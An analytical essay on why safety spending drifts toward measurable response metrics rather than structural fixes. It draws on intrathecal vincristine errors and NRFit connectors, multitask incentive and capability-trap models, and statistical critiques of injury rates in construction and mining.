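# Why safety spending favours measurable response over structural fixes

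## Response metrics, structural fixes and the claim to be tested

Organisations that do hazardous work spend their safety money in two broad ways. They pay people to notice and deal with trouble, and they change equipment, materials or processes so that the trouble cannot arise. Noticing and responding produces numbers, such as staff trained, alerts closed and minutes from alarm to repair. Redesign often produces nothing anyone can count, because its result is an accident that does not happen. People who work on safety in hospitals, heavy industry and cybersecurity often complain that this difference shifts budgets toward work that can be counted and away from changes that would do more good. The same complaint is now made about companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), which can publish a test score far more easily than they can show that a design is safe. The complaint is plausible,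 but the evidence for it is uneven.

### A drug in the wrong tube

Vincristine is a chemotherapy drug that is given into a vein and is usually fatal if injected into the fluid around the spinal cord. Viscusi, Hugo and colleagues (2020), in *Neuraxial and peripheral misconnection events leading to wrong-route medication errors*, found 19 published cases in which vincristine was given by the wrong route, and 15 of those patients died. Some people on vincristine also need other drugs injected into the spinal fluid (the intrathecal route). For decades, the syringes and needles for both routes used the same fitting, the Luer connector, so nothing physically stopped a doctor from attaching the wrong syringe to a spinal needle. A doctor at the Queen's Medical Centre in Nottingham made this mistake on 4 January 2001, and the patient, Wayne Jowett, died.

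An external inquiry reported in April. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the *External Inquiry into the adverse incident that occurred at Queen's Medical Centre* (2001), its recommendations included separate prescription charts for intrathecal drugs, formal training for junior doctors, tighter checking, clearer labels and a publicity campaign about vincristine. The inquiry also called for a new spinal needle with a different connection.

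A hospital can retrain its doctors and report the number the same week. National guidance followed in November 2001 and required hospitals to keep a register of staff they had certified as trained and competent to give intrathecal chemotherapy, according to the Chief Medical Officer's *CMO Annual Report 2004*. The new connector took much longer. Work on an international standard for incompatible connectors dates from 2010, and the first products for spinal use, sold as NRFit, came on the market in 2017. Gaps in the range and a fragile supply chain then delayed hospitals in adopting them. NHS England's *Transition to NRFit™ connectors for intrathecal and epidural procedures* (2024), an alert to every hospital that performs such procedures, set a deadline of 31 January 2025, almost 24 years after the inquiry had asked for the needle. Irish hospitals have until November 2027. In 2010, Noble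 and Donaldson's *The quest to eliminate intrathecal vincristine errors* called the problem a "classic systems error" that had resisted solution for nearly 40 years.

The paperwork may well have worked, even though it appears to have stood in for engineering. Franklin, Panesar and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying systems failures in the pathway to a catastrophic event*, searched nine million incident reports from England and Wales for problems with vinca alkaloids, the drug family that includes vincristine. The United Kingdom had no reported spinal injection of these drugs between 2001 and the paper's publication, three years before NRFit needles went on sale. The researchers did find 38 reports of problems at earlier steps, none of which harmed a patient. Most often, staff had failed to keep the two kinds of drug apart in time (16 reports) or place (8). Six reports involved problems that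 the national procedure did not cover.

The equipment changed as well as the procedure. Clinical Services Journal's *Fatalities prompt new guidance on chemotherapy drug* describes advice from the UK's patient safety agency to prepare vinca drugs in 50 ml bags instead of syringes. A bag hanging from a drip stand is much harder to mistake for a spinal injection, so this was a cheap design change. Nobody can say how much of the clean record is due to the training, the bags or luck.

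The connectors' own success is even harder to see, and a manager who judged them by NHS England's count of Never Events would conclude that they had done nothing. Never Events are serious incidents that hospitals should be able to prevent entirely. NHS England's *Never Events* for 2022–23, the last full reporting year before the alert, lists 17 cases of medication given by the wrong route. The provisional figure for 2025–26, the first full year after the deadline, is also 17. Neither count includes a spinal or epidural case (an epidural goes into the space just outside the spinal fluid). Such errors can still happen without appearing in the count, since the 2024 alert quotes recent reports of drugs that went into epidural lines by mistake. Most of the listed events, 11 in the earlier year and 15 in the later, involved oral medicine that staff had put into a vein, which a spinal connector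 cannot prevent. ECRI's *Survey results reveal tubing misconnections are common and underreported* explains that this error can happen when staff draw up an oral liquid in a syringe that fits an intravenous line.

Rarity also makes it harder to tell whether a structural fix works. Suppose a country averages one fatal spinal misconnection every ten years, and these occur independently. Even if new connectors are useless, the country has about a 61% chance of recording no fatal misconnections in the five years after fitting them (e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61).

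Estimates of how many errors the connectors could prevent vary widely. Viscusi and colleagues collected 133 published misconnections from 25 countries over 20 years, with 26 deaths, but could not calculate a rate because nobody records how many procedures went well. Two of the four authors worked for Becton Dickinson, a maker of medical devices. HSE's *Implementation of NRFit™* (2025), the alert from Ireland's public health service, counts 20 incidents in 18 months in which a drug went into the wrong line, and judges that the connectors might have prevented seven. Safer Care Victoria's *Preventing neuraxial drug errors* cites an unpublished Australian and New Zealand analysis which estimates that the connectors could prevent 80% of spinal and epidural errors, a narrower group.

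### Terms

A *response metric* measures the amount of safety activity or its speed. Examples are the number of names on the chemotherapy register, time to repair, alerts closed and software bugs patched.

A *structural fix* is a change to a design, material, process or system that removes a hazard or makes an error impossible, without relying on people to notice and react. The NRFit connector is a structural fix, but a bright warning label on a Luer syringe is not, because someone still has to read it.

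Something is *legible* if an outsider, such as a board, regulator or customer, can easily see, count and compare it. Legibility depends largely on how soon the data arrive. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015), a guide to investigating harm in hospitals, gives the example of new technology that gets staff to clean their hands. A hospital can check whether staff use it by watching 100 encounters with patients over seven days and looking for 95% compliance. Data on whether it reduces infections, say by 20%, arrive later.

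*Drift* is a shift of money and attention toward easily measured activity, beyond what that activity's effect on risk justifies. If a register and some training really did bring vincristine deaths in Britain to zero at small cost, then paying for them was a good decision and not drift, however easy they were to measure.

This idea is closely related to Goodhart's law and Campbell's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The American psychologist Donald Campbell observed that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative indicator for decisions, the more they will corrupt it and distort the activity it monitors. Drift can occur without either effect. For example, every name on a hospital's register might belong to a competent doctor, and the hospital could still put too much into registers and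 too little into needles. Economists have formal models in which effort shifts this way without any cheating.

### Ranking safety measures

Industry ranked safety measures long before hospitals did. The best-known ranking is the hierarchy of controls, and the version from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health has five levels. Elimination, at the top, removes the hazard, as when builders assemble a roof frame on the ground so that nobody works at height, or a factory drops a toxic solvent from its process. Substitution replaces the hazard with a lesser one, for example by using water-based paint instead of solvent-based paint, or one standard pump instead of a mixture of older devices. Engineering controls leave the hazard in place but put something between it and people, such as a machine guard, an extraction fan, or software that holds back a prescription until a pharmacist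 has checked it. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, warning signs or structured handovers between shifts. Protective equipment, such as gloves and respirators, comes last because it protects only those who wear it properly.

The hospital examples here come from *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2017), which also sets out the assumptions behind the ranking. Incidents come from exposure to hazards, so removing the hazard should work best. People are fallible, so measures that do not depend on them should work better than measures that do. The higher measures also tend to be harder to design and put in place. This last assumption means that an organisation may have a sound reason for choosing a lower one.

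In 2001 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large hospital system for military veterans, adapted the idea for *root cause analysis*, a formal inquiry into the causes of a harmful event that also recommends corrective actions. The VA's *action hierarchy* ranks those actions as stronger, intermediate or weaker, with actions ranking higher the less they depend on human memory and vigilance. The examples below come from the National Patient Safety Foundation's guide.

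| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stronger | Tubing with fittings that connect only the correct way; powered sliding doors in place of revolving doors, to reduce falls; one make and model of medication pump throughout the hospital |
| Intermediate | Two nurses who calculate a high-risk dose independently; computer alerts for drug interactions; checklists before surgery |
| Weaker | Warning labels and audible alarms; a new policy that tells staff to check drip sites every two hours; training on equipment that is hard to use |

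A single incident can prompt weaker, intermediate and stronger actions. In an example from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2019), a patient slides off a chair while nurses are washing him in the shower. The weaker action is to retrain the nurses in the showering procedure. The intermediate action is to identify patients likely to fall and bring extra staff. The stronger action is to use a shower chair with secure straps.

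"Stronger action" and "structural fix" overlap heavily but are not the same. The VA's stronger level includes visible involvement by hospital leaders, which may be worthwhile but does not make any error impossible. Computer alerts change a system, but they are not structural fixes in the sense used here because they rely on a doctor to read them.

The ranking is also open to dispute. Liberati and colleagues found, as other audits have, that hospital teams mostly choose administrative controls, but they doubt that this shows the teams chose badly. Training can mean a lecture or a realistic group simulation, and the two do not have equal effects. The VA scale partly reflects this by ranking simulation training as intermediate. If staff make an error because they do not know a procedure, teaching them may help more than any device. A highly ranked measure also achieves little if nobody adopts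 it. Liberati and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy, applied straightforwardly to clinical work, "lacks validity and usefulness". That seems too harsh for cases like the spinal connector, where the mechanism is plain, but they are right that the ranking is largely a presumption. An action's place on the scale shows how much it depends on people, but showing that it prevents harm requires separate evidence.

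### Three claims in one

Organisations need both response and structural fixes. British hospitals had to protect patients before a safe connector existed, and they still need careful procedures now that one does. *Refractory Status Epilepticus Following Erroneous Intrathecal Injection of Tranexamic Acid*, a 2026 case report on a drug that causes seizures when it reaches the spinal fluid, recommends the new connectors but notes that they may not help when someone fills the correct syringe from the wrong vial. The National Patient Safety Foundation regards training and policy changes as often necessary but unlikely to be enough alone.

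Some response metrics are also worth tracking. When a heart has stopped or an intruder is copying files, delay causes much of the harm, so it is useful to know whether responses are getting faster. An action can also be both measurable and structural. The 2024 alert told hospitals to identify every location and order code for the devices they had to replace. A hospital's board can track the share of devices replaced each month, which measures how much of the hazard has been removed.

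With those allowances, the complaint about safety spending breaks into three claims that evidence can test separately:

1. The metrics track risk poorly.
2. Money and attention follow the metrics.
3. The same money spent on structural fixes would reduce risk more.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. An injury count might be mostly noise, and the company might ignore it when setting budgets. Or a board might base its budget strictly on a response time and be right to do so, because that response time predicts deaths.

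Researchers can test the first claim by comparing a metric with the serious harm that follows. The count of wrong-route Never Events is a poor guide to spinal risk, since it was 17 both before and after the switch and included no spinal cases in either year. It may still be a fair guide to errors with oral medicines.

Testing the second claim requires budgets and staffing records, or a comparison from before and after a target was introduced. The long wait for the connector is weak evidence, because many countries had to agree on a standard and manufacturers had to complete the range. The NHS also issued six alerts on the subject between 2007 and 2017, which does not suggest that it had lost interest. Some hospitals may have put off the switch because nobody was counting it, but the delay alone cannot show that.

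The third claim is the hardest to test because it requires knowing the costs and results of both options. HSE expects the connectors to have a slightly higher price at first, which should fall as demand grows, but there is no good figure for the deaths they would avoid. For vincristine in Britain, the extra benefit may be small because the existing precautions seem to have worked well. It is probably larger for everyday epidurals, for which hospitals never introduced the same registers and checks.

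## Models of why effort goes to what can be measured

Economists and management researchers have formally modelled two ways that money and attention could shift toward what is measured, even among honest people who care about safety. In one, a worker with limited hours may give more of them to the task that earns a reward. In the other, a manager who cuts prevention may see results improve for months before they get worse, and so conclude that the cut was wise. The models identify what would have to be true for this shift to happen, including some demanding conditions, but they cannot show that it happens in real hospitals or refineries.

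### One bonus, two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) started from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, because the tests covered only basic skills. The usual economic models of pay could not represent this dispute because the worker in them had only one task. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the worker several tasks, some of which the employer could measure better than others. They saw the same problem in factories, where a worker paid a fixed sum per item may produce more items but take less care of the machines.

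In the model, an employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that rises in proportion to measured performance. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each of two tasks, weighing the pay against the burden of the effort. The most important factor is whether effort on one task makes effort on the other more burdensome, as it does when both take time from the same working day.

A small example shows the mechanism. Let e1 be a safety engineer's effort on response, such as handling alerts, and e2 the effort on structural fixes. The personal cost of the two together is

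½(e1² + e2² + 2γe1e2), with γ = 0.5.

The number γ measures how strongly the tasks compete. Suppose the engineer also cares about both kinds of work, enough to value each unit of effort at 1 without any extra pay. The employer can measure only response and adds a bonus b for each unit of it. The engineer then works at each task until the cost of a little more effort equals the reward for it:

e1 + 0.5e2 = 1 + b  
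0.5e1 + e2 = 1

Solving these gives e1 = (0.5 + b)/0.75 and e2 = (0.5 − 0.5b)/0.75. The last column of the table assumes that a unit of structural effort is worth three times as much to the employer as a unit of response.

| Bonus on response | Response effort | Structural effort | Total effort | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
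| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With a bonus of 1, response effort triples and total effort rises by half, but the value of the work falls by a quarter. A board that saw only the response figures would conclude that the bonus had worked very well.

Whether the bonus does harm depends on the assumed three-to-one ratio between the value of structural and response effort. Each extra unit of response effort displaces half a unit of structural effort, so the bonus reduces total value only if structural effort is worth more than twice as much as response effort. If it were worth one and a half times as much, the same bonus of 1 would raise total value from 1.67 to 2.00. The shift in effort would look the same in staffing records either way, so deciding whether it counts as drift requires an estimate of what each kind of work is worth.

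The result also depends on γ. If the tasks do not compete (γ = 0), a bonus of 0.5 raises response effort from 1 to 1.5 and leaves structural effort at 1. If work on one makes the other easier (γ = −0.5), the same bonus raises response effort from 2 to 2.67 and structural effort from 2 to 2.33. This could happen where an engineer who investigates alerts learns which parts of the design keep failing. If γ = 1, the cost depends only on total effort, and even a tiny bonus moves all of it to response.

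Holmstrom and Milgrom build most of their later results on that extreme case. One concerns a builder remodelling a house. The owner can see whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure attention to detail, and a job done without any care is worth nothing. Up to a certain number of hours, the builder is happy to work and does not mind how the time is divided, so an owner paying a flat fee can ask for a sensible split. With any bonus for punctuality, the builder is no longer indifferent, because each hour of careful work now costs the builder money. The best contract therefore contains no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

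The proof relies on the assumption that punctual but careless work is worthless. This is rarely true of safety work. For example, a resuscitation team still saves lives in a badly designed hospital. The builder's case is a reason to be wary of large rewards for response, but it does not show that the right reward is zero.

### Better metrics or weaker rewards

People who worry about a crude response metric often want to replace it with a more accurate one. In the multitask model this may not help. When the employer cannot measure the other task at all, the best bonus is

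b = (B1 − B2 × C12/C22) / [1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22)].

B1 and B2 are what the employer gains from a little more effort on response and on structural fixes, respectively. C12/C22 is how much structural effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of response effort. In the denominator, r is how much the worker dislikes risk, σ² is the amount of random error in the response metric, and the terms in C describe how quickly effort becomes harder for the worker.

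Random error appears only in the denominator, so a more accurate metric cannot change the sign of the bonus. In the example above, the numerator is 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, so the employer should penalise response effort. The best penalty is about 0.29 with a noisy metric (rσ² = 1) and 0.5 with a perfect one. Greater accuracy strengthens the case for a penalty because the main problem is that structural work isn't measured, and the employer can encourage that work only by making response less attractive.

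Taken literally, this advice is bad, because at a penalty of 0.5 the engineer in the example stops responding to alerts altogether. This happens because the simplified example assumes that every unit of response effort is worth the same. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume diminishing benefits in their general model, so the first hour of emergency cover can be worth far more than the tenth. They also note that a penalty is useless when workers can effortlessly lower their measured performance. Staff who lost money for fast repairs could record them as slower. In practice, the advice is usually to offer a small bonus or none.

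If the employer in the example could measure both tasks and paid a bonus of 0.5 on each, effort on each task would rise to 1.0 and total value to 4.0, compared with 2.67 without any bonus. Weaker incentives are the remedy when nobody can measure the structural work, but sometimes it can be measured. For example, a hospital can count the unsafe connectors it has replaced. A poor measure, however, makes pay depend partly on luck, and workers want compensation for that.

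Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also implies that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong bonuses, and the others to a second worker, with weaker bonuses and a lighter load. They warn that the model exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks. For safety, the split might mean one team for incidents and another for redesign. The same problem would then recur for whoever decides how large each team should be, because that person may answer to a board that sees numbers from only one of them.

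A deeper problem with using this model to explain drift is that its employer knows what structural work is worth, foresees how the worker will react and sets the bonus accordingly. Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why so many jobs carry no bonus, and they cite fast-food chains as evidence. Franchise holders kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus on sales or profit. They argue that a bonus would draw a manager's attention away from the restaurant's long-term value. If safety directors were as far-sighted as these chains, they would keep the rewards for response low and drift would be rare.

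Effort drifts toward measurable work only if the rewards come from someone who cannot see structural work or undervalues it. That could be a regulator who publishes response times, a customer who compares suppliers by test scores, voters who reward disaster relief more than preparedness, or a manager inside the organisation who has misread the evidence.

### The capability trap

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes how a capable manager could misread the situation. Repenning and Sterman had spent a decade studying why companies fail to keep up programmes that improve their work, and had done more than a dozen detailed case studies in industries such as chemicals, oil, cars and semiconductors. The title comes from an engineer at a car company.

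A factory's output depends on how long people work and on the factory's capability, meaning the condition of its machines, designs and procedures and the skill of its staff. Capability is a stock that maintenance, training and redesign slowly build up and that wear, staff turnover and obsolescence slowly run down. A programme to improve simple machines may take a few months to show results, and one to improve product development may take several years.

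When output falls short of its target, managers can close the gap in two ways:

- They can get people to work harder, through overtime, tighter targets and more frequent progress reports. Output rises at once but only for as long as the extra effort lasts.
- They can get people to work smarter, by putting time into maintenance, training or finding the causes of defects. This raises the output of every later hour, but the benefit comes late and some attempts fail.

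Working harder is often the right choice, such as when a production line stops while an important customer is waiting. Trouble starts when people have no spare hours left and make time for production by skipping maintenance and training. Output rises further at first, because skipped maintenance takes time to cause breakdowns. When the machines do break down, output falls further below target than before, and managers respond by demanding still more production. Repenning and Sterman call this cycle the *capability trap*. It can also run in the opposite direction, when fewer breakdowns leave mechanics more time to prevent the next ones.

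*Making the Numbers?* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson, 2014) expresses the idea in equations that show how long the early gains can last. In one version, output equals the square root of the product of capability and production hours, and capability falls by a fixed fraction each month unless people renew it. A plant with 100 hours to divide between production and improvement can sustain the most output by splitting them evenly. If capability is measured in units that make it eventually settle at the number of improvement hours, this split gives capability of 50 and output of 50.

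Now the manager moves 30 hours from improvement to production. Output rises at once to √(50 × 80), or about 63. Capability then falls toward 20 and output toward 40. If improvements last 12 months on average, output stays above its old level for almost a year. If the manager reverses the decision after capability has fallen to about 20, output drops immediately from 40 to about 32, takes six months to get back to 40, and only then rises above that level. A manager reviewed every quarter would look good after cutting improvement time and bad after restoring it.

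Managers may also misread why output rose. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a manager needs six more productive hours a week from each worker and applies pressure. The workers find two hours by cutting breaks and web browsing, and four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees six extra hours and concludes that people had been slacking, which overstates the effect of the pressure on their effort by a factor of three. When output falls months later, it seems obvious to the manager that they are slacking again. Workers make the misunderstanding worse by hiding their shortcuts, and companies promote the people who rescue troubled projects. One project leader told the researchers that he had risen to his position by doing this.

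The paper gives figures for two companies that escaped the trap. The chemicals company Du Pont found in 1991 that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the best firms in its industry, yet its plants were running 10–15% less of the time. It also had more maintenance staff for the value of its plants than its competitors, and those staff worked more overtime. A team led by the manager Winston Ledet built a simulation of the problem and turned it into a game. Players who kept cutting planned maintenance saved money at first, but then their plant deteriorated. When players invested in planned maintenance, costs rose and running time fell before both improved. By the end of 1992, about 1,200 employees had taken part in workshops using the game.

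At plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, the average time between pump failures rose by 12% with each doubling of operating experience, and direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%. At 23 comparable plants without the programme, the time between failures rose by 5% per doubling and costs rose by 7%. Company-wide cost cuts later took staff away and limited the programme's spread.

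The second company was British Petroleum, whose refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, as the managers had learned to expect. By 1998 pumps ran for an average of 58 months between failures, up from 12, and annual pump failures had fallen from more than 640 in 1991 to 131. Safety incidents and lost hours fell to a quarter of their former level. Repenning and Sterman put the gains at $43 million a year for a cost of $320,000, a ratio of about 134 to 1 (printed as 143 to 1 in the paper). One team, whose members had known for eight years how to stop the plant from burning off waste butane, did so in two weeks for $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year.

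These results are impressive, but they are weaker evidence for drift than they look. Repenning and Sterman chose the two cases because they were successes. Du Pont had a comparison group, but the paper does not describe how plants came to join the programme, and keen managers may have joined first. Lima had no comparison group, and BP announced midway that it would sell the refinery and then that it would close it. Some employees left, and the rest had an unusually strong reason to make the refinery succeed. Most of the figures also concern reliability and cost rather than safety. The cases support the claim that organisations can underinvest for years in prevention that would pay for itself, but they do not show how often this happens or how much of it is due to metrics.

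Lima's best evidence was itself a metric, the average time between pump failures, which measures how often the equipment breaks. Mean time to repair measures only how quickly someone fixes it. A refinery that tracked only repair times could have become very fast at repairing pumps without preventing avoidable failures.

### Why disaster is only occasional

Companies often sacrifice long-term investment, and few would survive their first bad year if skipping prevention started an unstoppable decline. Rahmandad and colleagues cite a 2005 survey by Graham and colleagues in which 78% of senior executives admitted giving up some long-term value for smoother earnings. Stock markets often reward this. Several accounting studies find that firms that meet their earnings targets later do better, including some that cut research to meet them, although at least one study finds lower returns later. German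 and Japanese managers face less pressure from investors for quick results, but there is no systematic evidence that their companies do better than British or American ones.

Rahmandad and colleagues add a rule to their model for how managers respond when revenue falls short. At a setting of 0, managers ignore revenue and concentrate on restoring capability. At 2, the maximum in the simulations, they move enough hours into earning revenue to cancel the shortfall. The simulated company always recovers if the setting is 1 or lower. At higher settings, it recovers only if capability stays above a threshold. Below that threshold, each attempt to rescue revenue further reduces the capability that produces it.

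The margin for error shrinks quickly as managers react more strongly. Under the paper's equations, the threshold is about 38% of the best level of capability when the setting is 1.5, and about 72% when it is 1.75. At 2 the threshold equals the best level, so even the smallest loss of capability can start a collapse. In one pair of simulations at 1.5, a company eventually recovers its capability after a temporary 25% fall in revenue, but an identical company never recovers after a 30% fall.

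A manager has almost no chance of finding such a threshold by experience. A modest cut to training during one downturn brings praise, and so does a deeper cut during the next. Each success makes the policy look safer, while the company may be moving closer to the threshold. Learning from companies that survive is misleading too. Rahmandad and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times for each combination of policy and volatility. Where demand was volatile and managers reacted strongly, most companies failed. The survivors had steady revenue and above-average returns, largely through luck, and an ambitious manager looking for someone to imitate would probably pick one of them.

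This model explains safety drift better than the plain capability trap because it allows for years in which cutting prevention does no visible harm. It also explains why a study of surviving firms could find that short-term targets are harmless. But it has been hard to check, because the threshold depends on a stock of capability that, by assumption, outsiders cannot observe, so almost any record of success followed by disaster fits. The model would be more convincing if someone measured capability independently, for example by inspecting equipment, and found that companies below a certain level were the ones that failed to recover.

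The authors suggest that companies should judge managers partly on how well they maintain capability, using the opinions of people who know the work as well as financial results. Their main example is General Electric, as described by its former chief executive, Jack Welch. They call the idea "tantalizingly underdeveloped".

### When the models predict no drift

All of these models assume that response and structural work compete for a scarce resource. In a small security team, the same engineer may have to choose between closing alerts and redesigning a login system. Hospital doctors who attend training on spinal injections do not negotiate an international standard for connectors, so these two kinds of work compete for money and managers' attention, if at all. Rahmandad and colleagues hold total hours fixed but acknowledge that a firm could add hours in the long run. An organisation that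 is hiring quickly can expand both kinds of work at once. Rising spending on response is therefore poor evidence of drift unless structural work shrinks or grows more slowly than its value justifies.

Delay matters because managers get credit for a decision before its consequences appear. If neglected maintenance caused a breakdown the next morning, few managers would neglect it. In the plant with 100 hours, the early gain lasts about as long as an average improvement does, so if capability decays in a month, managers see a warning within a month. But Rahmandad and colleagues find that companies with short-lived capability are more likely to collapse when a downturn persists. The butane case at Lima also suggests that delay isn't the whole explanation, since the fix took two weeks but wasn't made for eight years. Repenning and Sterman attribute the wait to a belief that nobody had time for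 improvements.

In safety, the capability trap is hardest to apply to rare accidents. At a refinery with more than 640 pump failures a year, poor maintenance causes problems every day. The failures take up mechanics' time, and that lost time causes more failures. A hospital that puts off buying safe spinal connectors has no extra work, and it may go decades without a death. The model's vicious cycle is missing, which leaves the simpler problem that nothing corrects an organisation that has spent too little. Such an organisation would look healthy until the accident, rather than spiralling into crisis as Du Pont's plants did, and it might look just as healthy if its spending were about right.

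The models also disagree about what happens if managers set targets for structural work. In the multitask example, paying for both tasks raises effort on both, because the engineer can always work more, though with greater personal strain. Repenning and Sterman studied a company whose engineers had no spare hours. Its general manager wanted a new product development process that everyone would follow and that would raise output by 50% in two years. The company spent millions on the process while launching many extra projects. One engineer described a team that worked from seven in the morning to eight at night and at weekends. Another admitted that they had "worked around" the new system to meet their deadlines. Managers concluded that engineers lacked discipline. If this case is typical, a target for structural fixes will produce mostly paperwork unless managers also remove some response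 work.

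## Statistical tests of injury rates and repair times

The multitask model represents a metric's random error as σ², which researchers have tried to measure for two common safety metrics. The recordable injury rate (TRIR) is the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 people. Mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time from the start or detection of an incident to its resolution. MTTR is a response metric; TRIR strictly isn't, because it counts harm rather than activity, but it is very legible. In *Safety Performance Measurement in Environmental, Social & Governance Frameworks*, Hallowell, Oguz Erkal and colleagues (2024) read 40 corporate sustainability reports, mainly from large construction, technology and energy companies, and found TRIR in 80% of them. Only three companies gave any figures for preventive work such as training.

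### What one year's injury rate reveals

Suppose a firm with about 500 workers has five recordable injuries in one million hours. Its TRIR is 5 × 200,000 / 1,000,000 = 1.0. If injuries happen independently and at a constant underlying rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly N injuries when λ are expected is

λ^N e^−λ / N!

The 95% interval for λ runs from about 1.6 to about 11.7. If λ were at the lower limit, five or more injuries would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper limit, five or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing by five gives a TRIR between about 0.3 and 2.3, so the firm's true rate could be anywhere from about a third of the reported rate to more than double it.

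Suppose two firms work the same number of hours, and one has five injuries while the other has ten, giving TRIRs of 1.0 and 2.0. If the firms were equally safe, chance alone would split 15 injuries at least this unevenly about 30% of the time, yet a client might well reject the second firm as twice as dangerous. If the first firm had five injuries, the second would need 15 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

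TRIR is more informative for larger firms. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) calculates intervals for firms of many sizes. With 10 million hours, or about 5,000 workers for a year, a TRIR of 1.0 has an interval of 0.76 to 1.32 and a TRIR of 2.0 has one of 1.64 to 2.43, so a single year of data can distinguish them. Small differences take far more data to detect, since a firm needs about 300 million hours of work to report a rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place. The paper's conclusion that TRIR is invalid for comparing companies "in nearly every practical circumstance" is therefore fair for small firms and small differences, but too strong for a large company whose injuries have doubled.

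When a period has no events, the rule of three gives the highest plausible rate, at 95% confidence, as three divided by the length of the period. This is because the chance of seeing no events when λ are expected is e^−λ, which falls to 5% when λ is about 3. A crew with no recordable injuries in 200,000 hours could have a true TRIR as high as 3.0. A firm of 500 people that has gone ten years without a death can rule out only a death rate above 60 a year per 100,000 full-time workers. Thirteen years without a reported spinal injection of vincristine in the United Kingdom rule out an underlying rate of more than about one every four years, provided that hospitals reported every case.

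### Ten construction companies

The intervals above follow from an assumed distribution. Hallowell and colleagues also tested TRIR on monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours from ten construction companies, all members of the research alliance that funded the work. The report's summary mentions 17 years of data, but its method section and the peer-reviewed version with the same title (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) both give 15. Both versions also give a total of 3.26 trillion hours, which cannot be right, since it would take about 109 million people working full time for 15 years. If the figure should be 3.26 billion, the ten companies had about 109,000 workers between them, which is believable.

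For each company, the researchers fitted several kinds of statistical model to past injury rates and kept the one that fitted best. They cross-validated it by fitting a model to most of the data and checking its predictions on the rest, and ran simulations to estimate how much of the result was chance. The best model predicted the observed rate in only 2–4% of trials, so they concluded that TRIR is 96–98% random. Past rates predicted future ones reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data.

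The 96–98% figure does not show that noise accounts for 96–98% of the variation in injury rates, because a model can miss the exact rate in most years even if it has the firm's true average right. If a firm averages five injuries a year, for example, a prediction of five every year would be right in only about 18% of years. The paper does not define a correct prediction, and refers readers to a doctoral thesis for the details. The 100-month result is easier to interpret, and it suggests that companies do differ in their underlying rates. However, few companies keep the same managers, methods and kinds of project for more than eight years, so a company may have changed by the time its rate is informative.

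Hallowell and colleagues also found no association between TRIR and deaths, and inferred that injuries and deaths "occur for different reasons". This could be true, since TRIR counts a cut finger that needs four stitches the same as a death. But they give neither the number of deaths nor a test statistic, and deaths are so rare that data from ten companies could easily miss a real link.

### Injuries and deaths in US mines

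The strongest evidence on the other side comes from mining. US mines must report injuries and also certain dangerous events that hurt nobody, such as roof falls, unplanned explosions and failures of hoisting equipment. *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) used reports from 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017 to test whether a mine's injuries and near misses in one year predicted a fatal event in the next. The mines had 469 deaths. The researchers counted all deaths at a mine in the same year as one fatal event, which left 413 events. This kept disasters such as the one at Upper Big Branch, which killed 29 miners in 2010, from dominating the results.

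Adjusted for hours worked, the odds of a fatal event were 2% higher for each injury in the previous year that led to missed workdays or restricted duty. They were 4% higher for each less serious reportable injury and 3% higher for each near miss. These effects compound, so ten extra near misses are associated with about 34% higher odds. Permanently disabling injuries had no significant effect.

The average chance of a fatal event was about 1 in 700 per mine per year, assuming every mine was active throughout. Many were not, so the true chance was somewhat higher. A 34% increase in a risk of that size could help a regulator choose which of several thousand mines to inspect first. It is much less useful to the manager of one mine, who will probably see no deaths next year whether the count is high or low.

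The result for injuries is also less stable than the sample size suggests. In 2018 Yorio and Moore studied an overlapping group of mines from 2000 to 2012 and found nearly the reverse. Permanently disabling injuries predicted fatal events, and the two milder kinds did not. Only near misses were significant in both studies. Yorio and colleagues consider the two papers together strong evidence that past incidents predict future ones, which seems right for near misses but overstated for injuries.

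The two research teams disagree partly because they tested different things:

| | Hallowell and colleagues | Yorio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Internal records of ten construction companies | Mandatory reports from 24,910 mines |
| Unit | One company in one month | One mine in one year |
| Predictor | Injury rate | Number of injuries or near misses, adjusted for hours |
| Outcome | Deaths | At least one death in the following year |

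The construction researchers modelled each company's record separately and checked whether its rises and falls followed a pattern. The mining researchers relied largely on differences between mines, and adjusted for hours worked but not for the type of mine, although their sample ranged from coal mines to sand and gravel pits. If coal mines have more injuries and more deaths per hour than gravel pits, injuries will predict deaths across the whole sample, even if no mine prevented a death by reducing its injury count. Both findings could then be correct. Injury counts would help to identify dangerous kinds of workplace, but year-to-year changes in one workplace's rate would be mostly chance.

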